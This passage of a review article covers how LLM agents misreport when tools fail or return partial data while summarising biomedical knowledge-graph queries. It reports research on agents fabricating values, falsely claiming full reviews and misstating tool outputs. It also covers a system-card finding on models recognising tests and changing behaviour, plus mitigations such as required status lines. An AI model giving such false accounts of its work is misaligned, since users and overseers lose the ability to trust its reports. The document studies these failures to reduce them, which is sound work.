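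A second model sorted each answer into one of four classes. Suppose the tool returns "#Zx!!" in place of a bank balance. In an honest report, the answering model withholds the balance and explains that the result was unreadable. In an unfaithful refusal, it also withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as that it can't access account balances, when the tool exists to do that. In a hedged answer, it gives a value with a warning. In a fabrication, it gives a value without a warning, whether it invents "$4,182.30" or repeats "#Zx!!" as the balance. Treating missing data as zero or "none" also counts as fabrication.

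The dishonest rate is the share of answers that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. Sethi and colleagues excluded 336 items from their main results because the user had asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds was true. On the remaining 688 items, their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a dishonest rate of 14.10% when prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The rate varied widely by type of failure. Each row below covers 86 items.

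| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable value | ok | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |

The model relayed errors that the tool reported, but it often didn't detect the problem when the tool reported success and returned nothing usable. The 45.3% figure probably overstates the harm, since it includes answers that just repeat the redaction placeholder, which would mislead few readers.

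The 8.1% may be too low for graph queries, because an empty result can be a plausible answer to them. An agent that gets no rows for "Which drugs inhibit Gene B?" has less reason to suspect a fault than one that gets no balance for a bank account, since every account has a balance.

The dishonest rate also varied with the prompt. It was 10.17% without the instruction to rely on the tool. With the prompts that three agent frameworks ship to developers, it was 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI, although the last two figures come from a simpler test procedure. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found none that specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

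They also report that adding the instruction to rely on the tool increased fabrication in three other models, by 17.49 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 6.24 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.33 for gpt-oss-20b. They add that the smaller models had higher rates overall. All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, on 100 tasks. In each task, the model sees a user's request and a record of a tool call that visibly failed, such as a web page that timed out or a missing attachment. Each model answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and human annotators scored all 3,600 responses. With no special instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that hadn't happened and 28.3% contained invented details. The rate of false success ranged from 6.0%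 for Llama 3.1 8B to 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models weren't safer on this test.

This differs from the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for reported errors, probably because the requests were different. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a fifth of the tasks forced a choice between given answers, and another fifth asked the model to conceal the failure. Among the first three models tested (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), 85.0% of forced-choice responses falsely claimed success. Rates were also high for requests to conceal the failure, but near zero for requests that were neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Forced-choice questions such as "Does Drug F interact with Gene B, yes or no?" are ordinary requests to a graph agent, but a timeout supports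 neither answer.

In both of these tests the model handles one broken step. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) tested agents on tasks of several steps with real files, a local web server and SQL databases. Each task had a way around the planned fault, so an agent could still reach the right answer. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the four agents were right 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated something wrong or unsupported as fact 17.3% of the time. That last figure ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. It includes ordinary mistakes made while working around a fault, which may be why even a visible timeout led to a fabricated answer in 14.7% of runs.

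One of their experiments comes close to the graph problem. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| Tool result | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

About one in five runs with an empty result ended in a fabricated answer. With 324 runs per condition, the difference between empty results and denials could be due to chance, but partial data clearly led to fabricated answers more often. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true total was $48,750. A row limit can truncate a graph result in the same way.

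Kaynar and colleagues think agents usually don't notice faulty tool results. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the agents had to act without writing out their reasoning, which suggests that writing it out sometimes helps them notice the problem.

### Claims about how much the agent searched

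"No link found" is also a claim about where the agent looked. An agent might query one predicate, get no results, and write that it searched the graph for any connection. In that case the query worked, but the agent described the search incorrectly.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on files instead of graphs. They asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code small enough to read in full. All the tools worked. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file uncovered.

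In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Together, these misleading reports made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file.

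Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, so these rates probably don't apply to a question that takes two or three graph queries. A graph agent's coverage is also easier to check than a file review's. If the system saves every query, as MedCP does, a reader can see which predicates the agent searched.

### What developers report about their own models

An agent can also receive a usable result and misreport it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pattern in which the model received a wrong or surprising tool result and typically claimed that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

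Anthropic's researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity linked to particular concepts) had influenced the output. The model had already calculated 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. The tool's 492 and the earlier calculation had opposing effects on the answer, and the calculation's effect was stronger. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't written 491 with intent to deceive. But features linked to deception and mistakes became active afterwards, so Anthropic also concluded that the model then recognised the discrepancy.

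The user got the right number but a false account of what the tool returned. An agent summarizing a graph would make the same error if it reported the edge it expected as the database's answer when the database had returned a different one. The case study doesn't show how often this happens. In the planted-error tests by Yang and colleagues, models adopted the tool's plausible wrong answer more often than not.

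Later system cards cover related problems. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models often invented tool calls and results when they had no tool to call. On prompts that called for a missing capability, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the card for those two models, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to the Opus 5 card, the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

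The improvement may not extend to every kind of report. In the file reviews, Fable 5 covered every file more often than any other model, but 40 of its 53 incomplete runs were still misleading. Developers' own tests may also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The card gives little information on whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

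### Status lines and evidence reports

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to report when data are unavailable and never invent a value. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, this instruction lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents had no indication that anything was missing.

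Sethi and colleagues had more success with a required status line. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It had to choose FAILED for any result it couldn't use, including error messages, empty results, and redacted or garbled values. The share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% (6 of 688). Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure status to report, lowered the share only to between 4.51% and 6.54%.

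The line also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. On a subset of the domains, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Software can read the line and flag the answer, which is useful because nearly half of the responses that left out the line were fabricated.

Every tool call in this test failed, however, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. The test therefore can't show how often the status line would make a model reject a good result. The wording is also wrong for a graph, because it classes every empty result as a failure. A correct query that finds no edge has succeeded, and the user needs to know that, so a graph agent would need a third status for "the query worked and found nothing". Sethi and colleagues also saw answers in which a correct FAILED was followed by a false explanation.

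Zhu and colleagues tested a longer format with four required fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. For Drug F, an agent might fill it in like this:

```
STATUS: The query ran and returned 0 rows.
EVIDENCE: Both names match nodes. No "treats" edge joins them.
LIMITATION: I did not search other predicates or longer paths.
NEXT ACTION: Search for any edge between the two nodes.
```

They compared this report with a plain instruction to be open about failures:

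| Outcome | No special instruction | Plain instruction | Four-field report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

False success rates also varied less across models with the four-field report. They were at most 2.0% for every model with that report, but reached 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3 with the plain instruction.

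Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so it isn't clear which change helped. The annotators could often recognise the format, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between annotators. The study also included no tasks in which the tool succeeded, so the high usefulness score applies only to blocked tasks, and an agent using this format might become too reluctant to report a valid result.

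Neither format helps when the agent can't tell what went wrong. If a misspelt name and a missing edge both produce an empty list, an agent can fill in all four fields carefully and still give the wrong reason. Sethi and colleagues suggest, as future work, having the tool report failures that are now hidden. Their results for server errors and timeouts make this promising. A graph tool could return one message when a name matches no node, another when the query times out, and a third when both nodes exist but no edge of the requested type joins them. The tool still couldn't detect a finding that its source databases never recorded.

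## Associations added from the model's memory

An agent can have correct records and still write an association that none of them contains. Claim 5 in the invented example, "Gene E also contributes to Disease C", is an error of this kind.

### Why well-known genes invite additions

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, predicting what is likely to come next from the preceding text and the patterns it learned in training. Nothing in this calculation limits the model to the records. Once a draft names Disease C and Gene B, other genes that papers often mention with the disease become likely to follow. The model can easily write a sentence about Gene E and Disease C, for example, if thousands of papers discuss them together.

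A model can also add unsupported details within an otherwise correct sentence. "Drug A, an approved kinase inhibitor, inhibits Gene B" reports the relationship in R1 correctly, but R1 doesn't include the drug's class or approval status.

Models can generally add more from memory about well-known subjects. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), which trained models to match biomedical terms to database identifiers, found that a term's frequency in the literature strongly predicted whether a model memorised it, up to a ceiling. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata, a public graph of general facts, has about them. From the least-covered entities to the best-covered, DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 0.354 to 0.472 and its precision from 0.374 to 0.480. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09 in every group, so the pattern depends on the model.

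*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes. It found that performance varied markedly with how much researchers had studied a gene, and that models often invented descriptions of genes with sparse annotation. A model may say less about such a gene, but what it says is less reliable. None of these studies counted additions to a summary, so the link between how well known a gene is and the number of additions is plausible but unmeasured.

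Even if Gene E does contribute to Disease C, a biologist who reads claim 5 will mistake it for a query result, because "also" puts it in the same list as the others. If the biologist had already read about Gene E in a review article, the summary will look like independent confirmation from a database, though the model may have learned the association from that same review. The addition also distorts any count, since three genes from the graph and two from memory look like five records.

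### When memory and the records disagree

In claim 5, the information added from memory doesn't contradict the records. When memory and the records conflict, the model has to favour one. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) compares seven models' answers from memory alone with their answers to the same questions using tools alone. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 14.1% of the time, and the rate reached 83.2% for one small model.

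Each model then had to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o relied on memory 41.9% of the time when the tool was right and memory was wrong, and on the tool 41.7% of the time in the opposite case. A prompt that warned about possible misinformation barely changed how often conflicts occurred. These models are old and the questions weren't specifically biomedical. Maths and science questions produced the most conflicts, so the rates for facts about genes could be quite different.

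In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on causal statements that contradict what the models learned in training. They followed each statement with a yes-or-no question that depended on it. In one example, the model is told to assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether rain would promote cactus growth. To answer yes, it has to combine that assumption with the fact, learned in training, that cacti grow in deserts.

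Without extra training, the models were right at least 90% of the time when the statement agreed with their stored knowledge, and between 60% and 75% of the time when it added something new. When the statement contradicted their stored knowledge, accuracy fell to around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

In the second part of the study, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an invented graph, then changed one edge in the prompt and asked two-hop questions. Other researchers use similar edits to measure how much an answer relies on its records. As an everyday example, if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy too, but moving New York to Canada should not change where the tower is.

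After further training on altered edges, these models made the opposite mistake of repeating the entity named in the altered edge, and they never did well on questions where that edge was irrelevant. Accuracy approached 100% only when the researchers mixed such questions into the original training.

Yamin and colleagues name two failures, context-ignoring and context-overfitting. In a graph summary, context-ignoring would mean that the model replaces a surprising record with an association from its memory, and context-overfitting would mean that it forces an irrelevant record into the answer.

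In the planted-error tests by Yang and colleagues, models usually adopted plausible wrong search results but adopted implausible ones much less often. Implausibility may also explain why models ignore context saying that rain makes deserts expand. If so, they are most likely to override the strangest-looking records, which may be the ones a biologist most wants to see.

Records can also conflict. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of conflicting health information, cites earlier findings that models tend to accept supplied text when it is coherent but rely on memory when it contradicts itself. A graph that holds both "Drug A inhibits Gene B" and "Drug A activates Gene B" could therefore lead a model to rely on memory.

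### Telling the model to use only the records

Developers usually try to control a model's use of its memory with a sentence in the prompt. A strict instruction tells the model to use only the supplied facts, while a permissive one lets it add its own knowledge. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measured the difference on 125 Wikidata questions, using two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

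Each prompt with a graph contained 50 triples, which are edges written as subject, predicate and object. Canedo used each question's reference query, rather than a search, to find the triples that lead to the answer, and made up the rest of the 50 with real facts about nearby entities. In another condition, the model received the triples for a different question.

The score is F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with the words in the correct one. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. F1 combines them:

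F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "South Korea" and the model writes "Korea", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A refusal scores about 0.

| Facts in the prompt | F1, memory allowed | F1, "only the provided facts" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Unrelated graph | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 | 0.035 |

The unrelated graph generally couldn't supply the answer, so the score of 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions it couldn't. These correct answers raise F1, but a faithfulness check would reject nearly all of them because no supplied triple supports them.

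The strict instruction almost eliminated answers from the model's memory. Canedo attributes the score of 0.005 to models declining to answer, which is desirable when the records don't contain the answer.

When given no facts, models scored more than eight times higher if they could use memory. The score of 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge, so it isn't an exact measure of how much an unrelated graph suppresses memory. The models also differed. GPT-5 scored 0.334 with no graph and 0.387 with an unrelated one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with the unrelated graph.

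Irrelevant triples did little harm if the answer path was present. In four of the models, replacing every triple outside the answer path with material from an unrelated question changed F1 by 0.003.

Even the strict instruction, which also required models to list the triples they had used, didn't keep out all unsupported material. When the prompt presented the graph as plain sentences, about 10% of the listed triples matched nothing in the graph. Some of these may be scoring errors, since Canedo found and fixed a matching fault that affected another format. Any others are unsupported statements that the model presented as evidence.

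Canedo also retracts an earlier finding, which suggested that graphs make answers to harder questions worse. The earlier analysis gave the strict instruction to models with a graph but let models without one answer from memory. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions, but this was the effect of forbidding memory. With the strict instruction in both conditions, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 on one-hop questions, 0.521 on two-hop questions and 0.268 on three-hop questions. The gain of 0.147 on four-hop questions could be due to chance, as there were only 12 of them.

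Canedo doesn't accept the apparent result in the table's first row, that the strict instruction lowers the score when the graph is correct. The strict prompt requires a line beginning "Answer:", whereas the permissive prompt allows free prose. The scoring program looks for that line and, if it finds none, tries to read the free text. The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher with this fallback on, but the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same replies. A fair test would need to request the same format under both instructions.

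Canedo measured short answers about general facts, not summaries of biomedical records. An agent could get full marks for naming the right drug and then add a sentence about Gene E that would not affect its score.

### Rare diseases and new findings

The value of a graph depends partly on what the model learned in training. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this with four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. Both authors work at Samyama, which makes the graph database they used. An agent wrote Cypher queries and passed the results to the model that answered.

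One set of questions came from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and used PrimeKG as the graph. Another used textbook facts about which drugs treat which diseases, and a third used fictional drugs and diseases that no model could have seen. The table gives ranges across the four models.

| Questions | Accuracy without graph | Accuracy with graph |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71–93% | 73–92% |
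| Textbook facts | 100% | 100% |
| Fictional facts | 21–23% | 99–100% |

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the model lacks the deciding fact. The fictional questions support this well. The textbook questions couldn't have shown a benefit, because the researchers chose facts that the models reliably knew.

The MedQA result is harder to explain. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru argue that the models had already learned what PrimeKG contains, but the weakest model got 29% of the questions wrong without the graph, so it had plenty of room to improve. PrimeKG may not have contained the facts needed to answer those questions, or the model may have reasoned badly from facts it had.

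Another test used 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, too recently for most of the models to have learned about them. Without the graph, the models still matched about 84% of the conditions to the right drug, largely because drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a type of antibiotic. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer called blastic plasmacytoid dendritic cell neoplasm. Its name doesn't indicate its use, and the models chose it in only 1 of 12 attempts from memory but got it right with the graph.

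A result for one drug is weak evidence about rare diseases in general, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave a test on a private clinical graph to future work. But the result is consistent with those from the fictional questions. When a summary concerns a rare disease or a new finding, the model has little relevant memory, so most of what it can usefully report has to come from the records. Anything it adds may be a guess from a name, and the reader can't distinguish a guess from knowledge. With a textbook disease, an addition is more likely to be true, but it lacks a source, and providing a source for each claim is the graph's main contribution there.

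### Background knowledge with a label

A summary that contains only what the records state can be hard to use. A reader who has never heard of Gene B will want to know what it does, and R1 doesn't include that. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, notes that a model sometimes needs its own knowledge "to connect concepts or make logical jumps". The guide offers a strict instruction, which tells the model to give a fixed refusal when information is missing, and a permissive one, which lets it add basic knowledge when it is confident.

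Confidence is a weak safeguard for associations, though, because a plausible answer from memory can be wrong, as *RBFOX1* was.

Restricting a model to the graph can also make it miss correct answers where the graph has gaps. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on PrimeKG that confines most of its reasoning to a small set of relevant edges. Compared with an earlier system, it raised average accuracy on short-answer questions from 31.5% to 36.0%, but accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, fell from 53.5% to 44.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to PrimeKG's sparse coverage of those questions.

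The natural compromise is to allow background knowledge and label it, but some prompts leave no room for a label. Under one prompt in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the model must combine the supplied text with its "own medical knowledge" and answer only yes or no. When ReGraM finds no relevant edges, it answers from memory and labels the answer by stating that evidence from the graph is missing.

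That label covers a whole answer, but claim 5 appeared in a summary that also reported real records. When ReGraM finds some edges but not enough, the model proposes the missing facts. A second model approves or rejects them, and the approved ones are added to the evidence. A reader would need a separate label on each added fact.

*KARLA* (2026) produces training examples by prompting a model to write a fluent paragraph based on triples, with "only minimal bridging language" added. The model marks each item from a triple with the name of its relation and leaves its own linking words unmarked. *HealthContradict* describes another approach, DisentQA, a model trained to give one answer from the supplied text and a separate one from memory.

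For claim 5, the agent could write, "Background, not from the query: Gene E is also thought to contribute to Disease C." This label works only if the model correctly identifies which statements came from memory, and none of these studies measured how reliably models do that in a summary. The agent can avoid some of this problem by querying the graph again for what it recalls. If the graph returns an edge between Gene E and Disease C, the agent can report it with its predicate, score and source. Otherwise, it can keep the label or leave the claim out.

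## Associations strengthened or joined together

Unlike claim 5 of the invented example, claims 2 and 3 are based on records, which makes them harder to catch. A reader who looks up Gene B will find its edge to Disease C and may not notice that the agent claimed more than the edge supports.

### From "associated with" to "causes"

Researchers who study exaggeration in science news rank claims by how strongly they assert a cause. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a scale with four levels, shown here with invented examples:

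| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship stated | Researchers measured Gene B in patients with Disease C |
| 1 | Correlational | Gene B is associated with Disease C |
| 2 | Conditional causal | Gene B might cause Disease C in some patients |
| 3 | Causal | Gene B causes Disease C |

R2 is at level 1 and claim 2 is at level 3. Milder wording can also move a claim from level 1 to level 3. The classifier in *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) treats "increase", "lead to" and "contribute to" as causal, and "associated with", "linked with" and "predictor" as correlational. By that standard, "Gene B contributes to Disease C" is a causal claim, although it looks like a cautious paraphrase of R2. The study also merges levels 1 and 2, because earlier research found that general readers often can't tell them apart, so even a faithful "associated with" may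 suggest a cause to some readers.

Scientists also strengthen claims. The same classifier found a causal claim in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, which usually can't establish a cause on their own. Training on biomedical papers exposes a model to many examples of this step from association to cause.

Sometimes the record an agent summarizes already overstates the finding. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly different parts of each paper stated its main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. Many text-mined edges come from abstracts, so an agent can repeat an overstated claim even when it reports the edge accurately.

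### From a path to a treatment

Claim 3 rests on an inference. Drug A inhibits Gene B, Gene B is associated with Disease C, and so Drug A treats Disease C. The conclusion needs at least four more premises, none of which is in the records:

| Missing premise | What could be true instead |
|---|---|
| Causation: Gene B's activity helps to cause the disease | The disease changes Gene B's activity, or something else changes both |
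| Direction: the disease involves too much activity | It involves too little, and the drug makes it worse |
| Tissue: the drug inhibits Gene B where the disease occurs | The drug never reaches that organ |
| Dose: patients can tolerate enough of the drug | The dose that inhibits Gene B is toxic |

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. Even if all four were true, Drug A might have other effects that cancel out the benefit, or another gene might take over Gene B's function. Drugs with a convincing mechanism therefore still need trials.

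*K-Paths* (2025) found that giving language models varied multi-hop paths from a biomedical graph significantly improved their predictions about how new drugs interact, without further training. But paths can improve predictions on average even if no single path proves the predicted interaction.

Some paths also explain a drug's effect better than others. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) starts from a predicted use for a drug and searches for paths that might explain it. The search favours paths through specific entities, since a gene linked to two diseases is more informative than one linked to hundreds. *DrugReason* (2026) keeps graph paths separate from mechanisms written by a language model, because a path may not fully describe how a drug works. One of its prompts has the model reason from the drug to the disease and then back, to check that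 the two directions are consistent.

A path justifies a hypothesis when the effects along it fit together and the summary presents the result as something to test. If R2 had recorded that excess activity of Gene B causes Disease C, the agent could reasonably have suggested that Drug A might help. As recorded, R2 makes Drug A only a candidate for study.

### SerenQA: summaries of drug-repurposing paths

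*Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this step most directly. Its benchmark, SerenQA, has 1,529 questions about drug repurposing (finding new uses for existing drugs). It uses a large part of the Clinical Knowledge Graph, with about 15.4 million nodes and 201.7 million edges.

For each question, the researchers hid roughly the most surprising fifth of the correct answers and removed the edges that led directly to them. They chose these answers in three ways: language models' rankings, experts' revisions of those rankings, and a formula for relevance, novelty and surprise. A model then had to retrieve the remaining answers with a Cypher query, explore up to three hops from them to find the hidden ones, and summarise the subgraph of nodes and edges it had explored.

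Retrieval became much harder as the number of hops grew. The scores below are F1, which here compares the set of answers retrieved with the correct set:

| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three or more hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.7% | 44.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.5% | 39.0% | 8.6% |

Many of the longer queries simply failed to run. Only 9.9% of DeepSeek-V3's two-hop queries ran without an error.

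The one-hop scores look too high, though. Wang and colleagues also report a hit rate, which they define as the share of correct answers that the query retrieved, and DeepSeek-V3's was 20.5% on one-hop questions. With recall that low, average F1 can't exceed 34%, so the reported F1 and hit rate can't describe the same set of queries. Both measures still fall sharply after one hop.

For the summaries, the prompt asked for about 200 words that named as many specific drugs, proteins, diseases and pathways as possible. It also told the model to focus on biological meaning, mechanism or "potential therapeutic relevance". A model judge then read three summaries, covering one, two and three hops, alongside a list of the edges. Its prompt asked how truthfully they reflected the graph "without inventing new entities, directions, or relations", on this scale:

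| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Completely faithful |
| 4 | Mostly faithful, with trivial changes of wording |
| 3 | A mixture of accurate and questionable claims |
| 2 | Largely unfaithful, with many doubtful claims |
| 1 | Almost entirely unfaithful |

The nine models averaged between 1.90 and 2.58. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest scores and DeepSeek-R1 70B the highest, but larger models weren't consistently better. Qwen 2.5 72B scored between 2.02 and 2.11, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B scored about 2.4.

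At face value, these scores put the typical summary closer to "largely unfaithful" than to "mostly faithful", but there are several reasons to doubt them. Wang and colleagues don't name the judge model or report any human check of its faithfulness scores. The judge was instructed to rely on its overall impression and to lower the score for missing context, which is a different fault from an unsupported claim. It also received entities as database codes, such as P29474 for the protein NOS3, so it may have marked down summaries that used ordinary names.

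The two prompts also conflict, because one calls for therapeutic relevance and the other penalises relations that aren't in the graph. A model that wrote "Drug A may treat Disease C" would be following its instructions but would probably lose marks. A single score also doesn't show how many summaries joined edges together and how many contained some other mistake.

One of the benchmark's own paths links the protein HSP90AA1 to NOS3 through NOS2 and an unnamed peptide that belongs to both NOS2 and NOS3. The path shows only that HSP90AA1 interacts with a protein that shares a stretch of sequence with NOS3. HSP90AA1 and NOS3 do belong to the same protein complex, but the path isn't evidence of that, and a summary that used it to claim a direct interaction would be unfaithful.

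Wang and colleagues also tested whether summaries helped models search for hidden answers. During exploration, a model normally received its own descriptions of the paths so far, but most models did better without them. When experts chose the hidden answers, DeepSeek-V3 found at least one in 6.1% of searches with the descriptions and 9.5% without them. Removing the descriptions also raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate from 6.7% to 8.6%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 2.6% to 1.8%.

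The researchers suggest that invented content in the summaries led the search astray. A shorter prompt could have had the same effect. According to their published algorithm, the model uses one prompt to write the descriptions that guide the search and, after the search ends, a different prompt to write the summaries the judge scored. The low faithfulness scores therefore can't directly explain the result.

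All the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no one appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. Retrieval has improved since then, judging by GPT-5.1's multi-hop results in the tests by Sarabadani and colleagues. It is unknown whether summaries of paths have improved as much.

### Direction, qualifiers and scores

SerenQA's prompts also show how an edge can lose its direction before a model summarises it. They use hyphens instead of arrows in paths. One example path ends with the protein GRIN2B, the predicate "TRANSLATED_INTO" and the gene GRIN2B, in that order. Read from left to right, this means that the protein is translated into the gene, which is backwards. A model can use basic biology to correct that, but not to correct "Gene B regulates Gene G" if both directions are plausible.

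Reversals may be rare when the source is clear. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined the opposite task, in which a model turns text into edges, and found that about 16 of 6,014 edges (0.27%) had a subtly distorted direction or meaning. The rate could be quite different for paths without arrows.

A dropped qualifier is harder to notice because the verb stays the same. If R1 applied only to liver cells and the summary left that out, a reader interested in a brain disease would have no reason to question whether the drug works in brain cells.

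Scores invite another kind of overstatement, because many of them run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities. For edges about proteins in tumour samples, Wang and colleagues calculated one number from how much of the protein was present and another from p-values for patient survival. They rescaled both before combining them, using the lowest and highest values in the data:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

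If the original scores run from 2 to 12, an edge that scores 10 is rescaled to 0.8. If someone then adds an edge that scores 22, the first edge drops to 0.4, although its evidence hasn't changed. Such a score can rank edges, but it isn't the chance that an edge is true. R2's score of 0.31 therefore doesn't support "there is a 31% chance that Gene B is linked to Disease C", unless whoever produced the score calibrated it as a probability.

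### Evidence from summaries of scientific papers

Far more research exists on how models summarise papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Coders looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion, illustrated here with invented sentences:

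| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a quantity | Drug A helps some patients | Drug A helps patients |
| Past to present tense | Drug A reduced symptoms | Drug A reduces symptoms |
| Description to advice | Patients benefited from Drug A | Doctors should prescribe Drug A |

The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract. When models summarized full articles, the odds were 4.85 times those for summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Odds differ from frequencies. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did.

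Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries of medical abstracts by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B than in the abstracts themselves, depending on the model and prompt. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it made broad conclusions less common in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries.

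One of the published examples contains the same error as claim 2. An abstract reported that each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders recorded this as a change of tense because they had no category for an association restated as a cause. The study therefore can't show how common such restatements are.

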